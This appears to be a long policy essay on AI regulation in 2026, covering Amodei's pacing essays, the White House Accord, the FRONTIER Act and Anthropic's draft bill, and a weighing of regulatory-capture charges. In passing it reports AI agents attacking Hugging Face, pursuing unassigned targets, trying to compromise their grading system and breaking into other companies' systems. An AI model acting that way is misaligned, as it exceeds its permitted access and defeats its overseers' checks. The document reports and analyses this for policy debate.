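The signers asked for the means to slow down but left open who would decide to use them. The request was modest, but it addressed a real obstacle. A lab that slowed down alone would fall behind, a situation Axios compared to a prisoner's dilemma. Jack Clark had described OpenAI's old "countries plan" as a prisoner's dilemma too, with governments as the prisoners.

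### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's September essay

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on September 9. He wrote on X that the people developing AI sincerely thought it might kill everyone before the end of the decade, and that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence." Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier to work on independent evaluations, saying that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety." Coxon was well placed to know what his colleagues believed, but his account could not show that they were right.

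Three days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that companies had to increase their models' capabilities more slowly, though he said progress would "still seem fast". In 2023 he had seen little sense in slowing down, when models could not yet act coherently on their own or carry out serious cyberattacks. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Amodei now called the situation "totally different" and thought that another year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could reduce the risk substantially, if developers used the time to improve safety.

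Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone after targets nobody told them to attack and had tried to compromise the system grading them. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Amodei worried a more capable swarm might take over "the entire internet" within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

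Amodei's plan had three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek an understanding with China while keeping its chip export controls. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The essay did not include a bill for the second, and Amodei did not want companies to stop training models.

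Altman agreed within hours and promised evaluators the same access to OpenAI. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reposted an earlier suggestion that competitors should review one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the "details need working through", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. In July, he had proposed an industry-wide standards body that would test models before release. In these replies, the executives mostly looked to evaluators, competitors and an industry body to check models, whereas Altman had asked for a federal agency in May 2023.

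Dave Karpf, who has long written about technology executives' manifestos, thought the plan failed on this point. Amodei had compared his evaluators to bank examiners, but *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that bank examiners have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. If a lab ignores an evaluator's report, the evaluator can only complain in public. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), the longer version of his critique, Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and takes this as a reason to stop trusting the competitors to regulate themselves.

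### Congress and the White House Accord

President Trump rejected the executives' call on September 14. He asked on social media when an industry's leaders had ever requested regulation that could bankrupt them, and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax." WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes several bills Congress was discussing at the time. The House had one week left before its break for the midterm elections.

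The most sweeping proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who planned to permanently ban companies from developing superintelligence. They defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance, or that could dominate people. The first part of this definition is closer to the usual definition of AGI, so the ban would take effect at a much lower level of capability than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

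Senator John Kennedy's narrower bill would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch that the company, not the government, would control. On September 16 he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. Senator Rand Paul objected that the requirement could apply to search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study superintelligence instead, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy refused because another study would mean more delay.

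The Senate's most serious effort involved Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report, says they were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions and send in government auditors to test its products. They were also debating whether to give federal courts a role in blocking unsafe models and whether to ban states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that the talks had stalled and the senators might not manage to introduce a bill before the election.

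On that same day Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signers were Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models would set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls would monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
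2. An internal team would check that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator would assess them independently.
4. A committee of the board would receive the reports and make sure that somebody fixed the problems.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. The accord gave the government no new power. The signers accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026), but Trump told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police" (ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord did not create a government-appointed auditor or a common way of testing models. Each company could therefore choose its own auditor and, until the signers agreed on standards,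 its own tests.

The accord went further than the promises seven companies made to the Biden White House in 2023, because it covered training as well as release and made a board committee responsible for the results. But Biden had followed those promises with an order that required companies to report. On the day of the accord, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and calling for a federal definition within 60 days.

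### Three plans for blocking a model

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *Politico* reported on October 16 that Anthropic had been showing congressional offices its own draft bill, and Amodei published an outline for legislation on November 30. The three plans differ most on when the government may block a model.

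| Plan | Who may block a model | On what showing | What happens to state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July) | The commerce secretary, by direct order | A written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk"; a preliminary one is enough for up to 45 days | States could not add duties on disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks | An imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage | Federal law would replace state rules on the same subjects, and apparently state powers to suspend a model |
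| Amodei's outline (November) | The government, through a defined administrative process | Unacceptable risk | Federal law would set a minimum, and he opposes broad limits on the states |

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft set almost the same threshold for catastrophe. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office puts it at 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. These figures were in a bipartisan House bill three months before Anthropic's draft leaked, though Spencer Ackerman attacked them as Anthropic's idea of how much harm the public must accept.

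Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on a preliminary judgment. The company would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too immediate. It could also demand a hearing where the secretary would have to justify the order, but no court could review the preliminary order except on constitutional grounds. A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a new one. A court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

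*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, would also set rules for the kind of controls that officials improvised that summer. An order could apply to "categories of persons", so the commerce secretary could again cut off foreign users, as the department did with Mythos and Fable in June. This time the secretary would have to state the reasons, tell Congress within three days and lift the order once the danger had passed. The act would be the only way for any official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. However, an official who gave another reason, such as distrust of a supplier, could argue that the act did not apply.

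The bill would also keep a good deal of information secret. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside auditors and give them access to unredacted records. The public would get a version without trade secrets or security details, and nobody could use the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the reports that officials held. Someone outside the company would at least be able to see what it withholds, which Jess Whittlestone had asked for after GPT-4.

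Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before it could suspend a model, and no other part of the government could suspend one. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the danger justifying a suspension would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the department but would not need a license.

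Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. His comments appear alongside those of harsher critics in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Bullock thought auditors without licenses would compete to offer the labs the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin pointed out that to block a model, the department would have to show in detail why nothing less would work, and the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. He thought the bill would leave people less protected than they already were, since it also seemed to stop states from suspending dangerous models. Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's frontier safety law, quoted Anthropic's June position that Congress should override state laws only with a rigorous federal regime.

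Anthropic had some reason to be wary of a strong executive. As Bullock observed, its draft weakened the provisions a president could most easily turn against a company he disliked, and the Pentagon had been trying to punish Anthropic since February. But the FRONTIER Act guards against such abuse through written findings, hearings and expiry dates, while Anthropic's draft does so by making the power very hard to use. If a danger really were imminent, there might not be time for the argument in court.

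Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him as saying that the company would rewrite the section on state laws to make it clearer that states could regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He also defended the court's role, writing that the aim was to let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards.

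Amodei's outline was much stronger. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, government agencies or organizations they license would test frontier models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as release. It would have to show only "unacceptable risk" rather than imminent catastrophe, and would no longer need a judge to act first. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, reports that Amodei meant his principles as a minimum and opposed broad federal override of state laws. But this was only an outline, not a bill, and it left open which agency would decide and what would count as unacceptable.

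### Limits on speed and on capability

The newest part of Amodei's outline was a legal limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, so that people could study the new model first. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compared the limit to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from speeding up.

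Anthropic had adopted a weaker rule for itself, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Any new model that advanced the frontier had to wait 14 days before it could work on future models, except on safety. The company had also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, to improve security and alignment, and had paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. A six-week delay is significant when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet, as the 14-day rule shows, Anthropic thought the law should go well beyond what it would do alone.

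Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. Amodei rejected a complete pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) because he considered it infeasible and believed that authoritarian states must not "build AI first".

thezvi reports in *AI #196* that by late November OpenAI had published figures showing how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, had improved over time. OpenAI called on other labs to do the same and proposed using this improvement as a measure of the pace of AI development. The yearly cap on capabilities that OpenAI had suggested in May 2023 would have needed a common measure of this kind.

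Perplexity would be a doubtful measure of how fast AI is advancing, however, because it misses much of what makes a model capable. Labs also improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, so a lab could stay within a limit on perplexity while its models grew more dangerous.

Even if the labs agreed on a measure and a limit, they might need the government's permission to keep to it. The Business Times had pointed out in September that antitrust enforcers might not let rival companies coordinate a slowdown.

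### Why the companies kept control

The government's main response to the warnings was an accord that created no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in early 2026, 65 percent of Americans, including 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans, said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Public opinion therefore does not explain why the government settled for so little. The survey came before the autumn's warnings, so it cannot show that they changed anyone's mind. People may also want more regulation because of concerns about jobs, scams or their children's use of chatbots rather than extinction.

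Trump's opposition explains more, because a bill needed his signature and he said in September that existing laws already gave the government enough power over the companies. Some people around him distrusted those giving the warnings, and David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The warnings also hurt AI stocks, which fell worldwide on the first trading day after Amodei's September essay, and the administration credited part of the economy's growth to AI.

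Trump was also partly right about existing powers. Without a new statute, his officials had suspended Anthropic's models in June and were deciding in July when OpenAI could release its own. The FRONTIER Act would have given the government more power over the labs but restricted the president, who would have had to give written reasons and accept hearings and deadlines. The White House already got much of what it wanted by asking, so it had little reason to accept those conditions.

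The companies made the choice easier. In June, Amodei had called for the government to be able to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). But only the part of his September plan that needed no law could be carried out immediately, and the accord's use of outside auditors closely resembles that part. Amodei later said that the accord "advocated similar steps". He published a fuller list of government powers two months after the accord.

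Congress may still go further. Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections and take control in January. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects the argument over who writes and enforces the rules to continue into 2027. Trump could veto any bill they pass, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house.

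## Did the warnings serve safety or commercial interests?

David Sacks answered Amodei's November outline with a charge he had been making against Anthropic since 2025. "The regulatory capture could not be more obvious," he wrote, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Other critics think the companies talk about catastrophe to advertise how powerful their products are. Many people who have worked at the labs think the warnings are sincere. Each explanation leads us to expect different behavior from the companies.

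| Why the companies warn | What they should do if this is right |
|---|---|
| Sincere concern | Say the same things in private as in public, accept real costs, and support rules that bind themselves most |
| A bid for protective regulation | Ask for rules that hurt small rivals and open-weight developers more than themselves, and resist exemptions |
| Advertising | Warn loudest when they have something to sell, and stop when the warnings start to hurt business |
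| Sincere concern that also pays | Warn consistently, but favor the safety measures that suit the business |

The explanation that the warnings were both sincere and commercially useful is the hardest to refute because it fits so many kinds of behavior. It is also quite plausible, since people often believe what suits them.

A company's motive doesn't show whether the danger is real or whether a proposed law would reduce it. OpenAI's staff may have sincerely feared GPT-2 in 2019, and they seem to have been wrong. Anthropic stood to gain from announcing that Mythos was unusually good at finding security flaws, but testers at the NSA were reportedly impressed by the same ability. Someone can also believe that AI might escape human control while thinking that a licensing agency would do nothing to prevent it.

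### Bootleggers, Baptists and "criti-hype"

The economist Bruce Yandle offered the best-known explanation of how moral concern and private profit can support the same law. In 1976 he joined a US government office that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he recalls that many regulators already knew a good deal of economics, and that some companies feared he would succeed in eliminating costly rules.

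Yandle's title refers to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they object to drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws shut down their legal competition for a day. Regulators are content because the rule is easy to administer. Yandle thought businesses gain most from such regulation when the public has a serious concern for it to address.

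The theory can apply even if the Baptists are sincere and alcohol is harmful. Yandle argued that a carefully constructed rule can block competition while the public thinks it serves only the public interest. A bootlegger's influence on an AI law would therefore show in the details, especially in who has to comply. The theory is awkward to apply to AI, though, because the Baptists and the bootleggers may be the same people. Amodei, for example, warns about AI and also runs a company that sells it.

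Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's inflated claims but presents them as threats instead of promises. For example, a critic who writes that social media can control people's minds helps the companies that sell advertising on that basis. Vice applied the idea to AI in a podcast episode about machines that fire nuclear weapons or turn everyone into paperclips, and said people say such things "when they're selling something."

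Vinsel was mainly criticizing academics and journalists, whereas the AI companies produce the frightening claims themselves. His idea also applies only where the claims are inflated. It fits the warnings about GPT-2 well but fits those of 2026 less well, because by then OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems.

### The accusers and their interests

Soon after the licensing campaign of 2023, prominent researchers accused AI companies of seeking regulatory capture. That October Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, said that large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the same accusation against Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies, by contrast wanted more regulation,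 and thought that talk of future superintelligence drew attention away from harms the companies were already causing.

The investor Marc Andreessen blamed officials as well. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) quotes him as saying that Biden administration officials told him in meetings that AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government." He said he was partly paraphrasing, and he had reason to be alarmed because his firm invests in start-ups. Even if accurate, his account shows what some officials wanted, not what the labs had asked for. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Vice President JD Vance also suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors.

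Sacks has made this accusation the longest. In October 2025 Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (Quartz, *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*). Sacks replied the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he thought was damaging start-ups.

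Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei also rebutted the charge and that Hoffman defended Anthropic, although he had helped fund its rival OpenAI.

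In May 2025, Sacks called loss of control and mass unemployment legitimate worries, but said that people were hyping them "to a level that there's simply no evidence for." He objected to the November 2026 outline on more practical grounds. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that the outline's requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses were building.

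He also asked whether Amodei knew what his own lobbyists had been pushing for. Safety advocates similarly complained that Anthropic's draft bill in October was much weaker than Amodei's public statements. But these complaints are poor evidence for the kind of capture Sacks described, because a company that wanted expensive rules to keep rivals out would have no reason to lobby for lighter ones.

The accusers have interests too. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that Sacks's investment firm had to sell some of its AI holdings when he became czar, but still had stakes in Musk's SpaceX and many AI start-ups. Some administration officials privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation. In May 2026, he persuaded Trump to scrap a planned order for an extended government review of AI models. Gizmodo had mocked Sacks in 2025 for worrying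 about every case of regulatory capture except his own.

Nearly everyone in the argument has a financial motive, including Sacks and, through Anthropic, Amodei. That does not make either of them wrong, and we cannot decide whom to believe from financial motives alone.

### Donors, evaluators and departing staff

The fullest version of the capture argument appeared in a conservative opinion column, Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). It points out that in September Amodei asked for outside audits but did not mention product liability. An audit costs about the same for a large company as for a small one, so it is a minor expense for the large one. Liability grows with the harm a product does and would cost Anthropic far more. Amodei also wanted the government to help rival labs discuss how fast each would develop AI. The column takes this as a sign that he knew the discussion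 would otherwise break antitrust law.

Amodei answered the point about liability in his November outline. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wanted to keep existing civil liability, so that a company that followed every AI rule would still have to pay for damage caused by its carelessness. Companies seeking protection usually ask for immunity from lawsuits if they comply. However, he had not yet put his proposal into a bill.

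The column also describes who funds the safety movement. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic, and both have funded groups that campaign for AI safety. Sacks accused METR, the evaluator that Amodei named as the kind of group he wanted inside the labs, of being "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff." Such ties are a fair reason to want evaluators whom neither the labs nor their investors choose. They are weaker evidence of a commercial motive, because Tallinn was funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed and may have invested because he feared that risk.

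The column raises similar suspicions about Jacob Coxon's resignation. It says he had worked at Anthropic for no more than four months, had once held a scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation, and got his first publicity from groups supported by Tallinn's donations. If so, Coxon probably did not learn to fear AI at Anthropic. But he seems unlikely to have been trying to help the company, since he accused it of gambling with people's lives two months before it sold shares to the public.

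People who leave the labs have mostly argued that the companies do too little about the danger, and their conduct is some of the best evidence that the staff are sincere. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares. Staff who stay often agree with those who leave. VandeHei and Allen report that many at both OpenAI and Anthropic think it is no longer safe to release the strongest models their companies have built, and that some want to stop training new ones.

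That makes it very hard to believe that the fear is just an act for customers or regulators. It is weaker evidence about the chief executives, who decide what to lobby for and have much more to lose.

### What a fixed cost does to small companies

Suppose that a new law makes every AI developer spend $10 million a year on audits, tests and reports. The cost would hardly affect Anthropic, because it would be about 0.015 percent of the company's yearly revenue, at the annual pace of $65 billion reported by Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* A start-up with yearly revenue of $20 million would have to spend half of it, which would drive it out of business.

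Now suppose the law exempts companies with yearly revenue below $500 million. The start-up pays nothing, and a company just above the line pays 2 percent of its revenue. California used a threshold of this size in SB 53, a 2025 law that makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. In an August 2026 post quoted by The Code, Amodei cited the exemption as proof that Anthropic tries to slow down the leading labs while "*advantaging* smaller competitors." He added that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a lower threshold and that Anthropic had objected to it. Under the capture theory, a large lab should have wanted the threshold as low as possible.

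A revenue threshold can miss a lab that raises billions from investors and trains a dangerous model before it sells anything. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal addressed this by adding a spending threshold. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover anyone who trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. Small models would remain exempt, including the custom ones that Sacks worried about. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates think some of those are dangerous, since people can download them and remove the safeguards. Exempting small developers therefore weakens the charge of regulatory capture but leaves gaps in the law.

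Thresholds also don't help large rivals that publish their model weights, and the suspicion that companies were seeking protection from competition is strongest here. The June proposal would require strong security for model weights. Depending on how officials wrote the rule, it could end large open models, because a developer can't publish its weights and also keep them secret. The Townhall column names Meta as the competitor with the most to lose. According to Kahn, Amodei said in his August post that he wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models". But OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly lobbied in private that summer to restrict Chinese open-weights models.

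Sacks also raised an objection that exempting start-ups would not answer. He predicted that companies would wait in long queues to have their models approved, as drivers do at a department of motor vehicles, while China went ahead. Kahn replied that most people are glad the state licenses drivers, and repeated a joke by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI does. A queue for the most advanced models would hurt the leading labs most, because their rivals would be catching up while they waited.

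### The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed

In early 2024 Kevin Wei of Harvard Law School and RAND asked people who work on AI policy how the industry was influencing it. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, reports on 17 anonymous interviews with congressional staff, academics, and members of think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They define capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, blocking a good law can count as capture, as can obtaining a bad one.

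Most interviewees worried that rules would be too weak or that there would be none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that AI companies had not yet made enough money from their products to be thinking about regulatory barriers. The other said that such barriers hardly matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs." The $10 million mentioned above would add only 1 percent to the cost of such a run.

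Interviewees mentioned some channels of influence much more often than others:

- agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions officials discuss (15 of 17 interviews)
- direct advocacy, such as private meetings (13)
- influence over academics, for instance through funding (10)
- controlling what information officials receive (9)
- the technical or social prestige of industry figures (7)
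- influence over the media (7)

One interviewee cited OpenAI's silence about how it built GPT-4 as a way of keeping officials uninformed. Another said that companies regularly told policymakers they must avoid regulation to win an "AI arms race" with China. Altman had used a story about China in 2017 to ask for money, and one official called the story a sales pitch. By 2024, companies were citing competition with China to argue against regulation.

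The study's sample was small and not random, and it covered only the United States, before any of the laws discussed here had passed. The study counted how many interviewees raised a subject, which does not measure how much influence the companies had. Most interviewees did not think that AI companies had already captured American policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that they had. The remark about companies not making money is also badly out of date, since a company with Anthropic's revenue has a market position to protect.

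Still, later research points the same way. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues identified 249 instances of the industry influencing policy by such means. The arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation, is red tape, and conflicts with the national interest. AI companies seem to influence policy mainly by calling regulation harmful, and much less by calling AI dangerous.

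### What the companies lobbied for

OpenAI's record in Europe fits that pattern. A month after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, Perrigo (2023) revealed in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that the company had worked to weaken the European Union's AI Act. Most of the lobbying came before his testimony. In September 2022, OpenAI wrote to European officials in a seven-page paper, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system" (eDiscovery Today (2023)). Microsoft and Google had similarly argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that put AI to a risky use, not on those that build general-purpose models.

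Lawmakers then dropped the draft language that OpenAI disliked. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights said the company "got what they asked for", according to International Business Times. OpenAI's influence is hard to judge because two much larger companies wanted the same thing. The final law still put some duties on the makers of general-purpose models.

OpenAI could say it was consistent, because GPT-3 was a weak model and the license Altman proposed was for future systems on the way to AGI. But a company that always wants strict rules for the next generation of AI and light ones for the models it sells will never have to follow the strict rules. This pattern is the best evidence that OpenAI's public position suited its business, and it does not fit the theory that OpenAI wanted burdensome rules to keep competitors out.

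A second test came in California in August 2024, when OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that it would slow innovation and that Congress should set the rules. Anthropic first asked for amendments, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm occurred. It then told Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not clearly endorse it. Amodei has since described the company as "ambivalent". In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder bill. OpenAI did not, and asked Newsom to let companies comply by meeting federal or European standards instead.

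Anthropic gave up little by supporting SB 53, because it already published a safety policy and test results. One of Wei's interviewees, a former congressional staffer, had described this strategy in general terms: a large company asks the government to make its existing practices compulsory so that competitors bear the same cost. The law's $500 million threshold meant that those competitors were other large companies, such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. Anthropic may have gained a small advantage over them, but the public also got information from labs that had been less willing to provide it.

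Anthropic asked for stronger government powers only in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed them. Anthropic had therefore supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. He thought Mythos had since made the danger undeniable, and that the government should be able to block unsafe models.

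Anthropic asked for light rules when it was a smaller company, and for strict ones once it had one of the best models in the world. Yandle's theory predicts this change, but so does the view that Anthropic's warnings were sincere, because the model that put the company ahead was also the one that frightened it. We therefore can't use the timing to decide which explanation is right.

The companies differ more clearly in their political donations. Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who shared its opposition to what it called misguided regulation. In August 2025 the firm, Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes most state regulation of AI and had more than $100 million to spend. Meta set up committees of its own. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports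 candidates who favor AI safeguards, and in June it promised "substantial financial backing" for its own proposals.

Brockman gave his own money, so his donations do not prove what OpenAI wants. But he is the company's president, and he co-signed its calls for international inspection in 2023 and for limits on superintelligence in November 2026. People who say a technology might escape human control do not usually pay to defeat politicians who want to regulate it. He may believe that only national or international rules would work, which is a respectable view, but it also postpones regulation.

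### Do the warnings sell?

The theory that the warnings were advertising is most plausible for the early years, when they brought companies publicity, recruits and investors and did them no harm. By late 2026 the warnings were hurting the companies. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that officials saw the leaders of AI companies as a "monumental political liability". The investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei's gloom had helped turn the public against AI and stir up opposition to data centers. According to Kahn, Amodei replied that the real cause was "a crisis of trust", and that the fairest criticism of the companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

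Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 was a rough test of whether the company used fear only as advertising. If it did, it should have dropped the warnings when they began to worry investors. Amodei did soften his forecast of mass job losses as the sale approached. But he made his strongest statement about catastrophe in September, two months before the offering, and it hurt AI stocks. A sales motive therefore fits how he handled the job forecast, but not the warning about catastrophe.

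Even so, a warning can advertise a product even if no one intends it to. In his November essay on the dangers of AI, Amodei explained that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own for security reasons, and that Claude had made the work much faster. According to Mynavi News, shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day. Investors had concluded from the essay that Claude could put other software companies out of business.

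Amodei wrote in the same essay that safety also helps Anthropic hire. He said many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Those companies then become more interested in the practice, thezvi reports. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He is describing the same combination of sincere concern and commercial benefit that he has been accused of. thezvi grants that it has good effects, but objects that Anthropic is also drawing its rivals into a race to superintelligence.

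### Evidence that would separate the accounts

Private documents are the most useful evidence because they are not written to impress customers. Emails released in Musk's lawsuit show that OpenAI's founders worried about an AGI dictatorship and a sudden leap in AI's abilities in private as well as in public. That counts against the idea that they invented the fear for marketing. But many of the emails were addressed to Musk, who feared AI himself and was funding the company, so they are less conclusive than they look.

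Actions that hurt a lab's own business are the next best evidence. In September 2026 Sacks argued that the labs do not need Washington's permission to slow down, so they can do it themselves if they mean what they say. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reported this test with approval. The test is a little unfair, since a lab that slows down alone falls behind, but it is reasonable to expect the labs to do something.

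Anthropic then delayed the training of its next model and moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and related work. Mynavi News reports that the company was moving more than 100 others and would delay the training again if its safeguards were not ready in January. All of this comes from Amodei, so it would be stronger evidence if METR's staff inside the company confirmed it. OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence of sincerity, because they followed its own dangerous failures.

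Supporting an outline is easy, so the most telling evidence may come in 2027, if Congress takes up a bill that could block a model. If Anthropic campaigns for a law as strong as Amodei's proposal, including the parts its October draft left out, it will be hard to argue that the company wants only convenient regulation. If its lobbyists quietly weaken the bill, Sacks will have been right that their actions don't match Amodei's words, though wrong about the direction of the mismatch.

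The evidence so far supports different verdicts for different companies. Anthropic's record fits the view that its concern is sincere and also benefits it commercially. It has supported laws that its competitors opposed or avoided, asked for exemptions for small companies, and accepted some delay. But until recently it preferred disclosure to enforcement, and it drafted a bill that protected its own interests rather well. thezvi judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that goes against its interests and sometimes doesn't, which seems fair.

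OpenAI's founders were probably sincere in their warnings in 2015, but since then the company has mostly resisted binding rules on the products it was selling at the time. The usual accusation of regulatory capture overlooks this resistance because it assumes that OpenAI wanted the strict regulation it asked for in public. Google's motives are harder to judge, because Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI lab, has warned about human extinction and proposed a standards body, while Google lobbied in Europe for lighter legal obligations on companies like itself.

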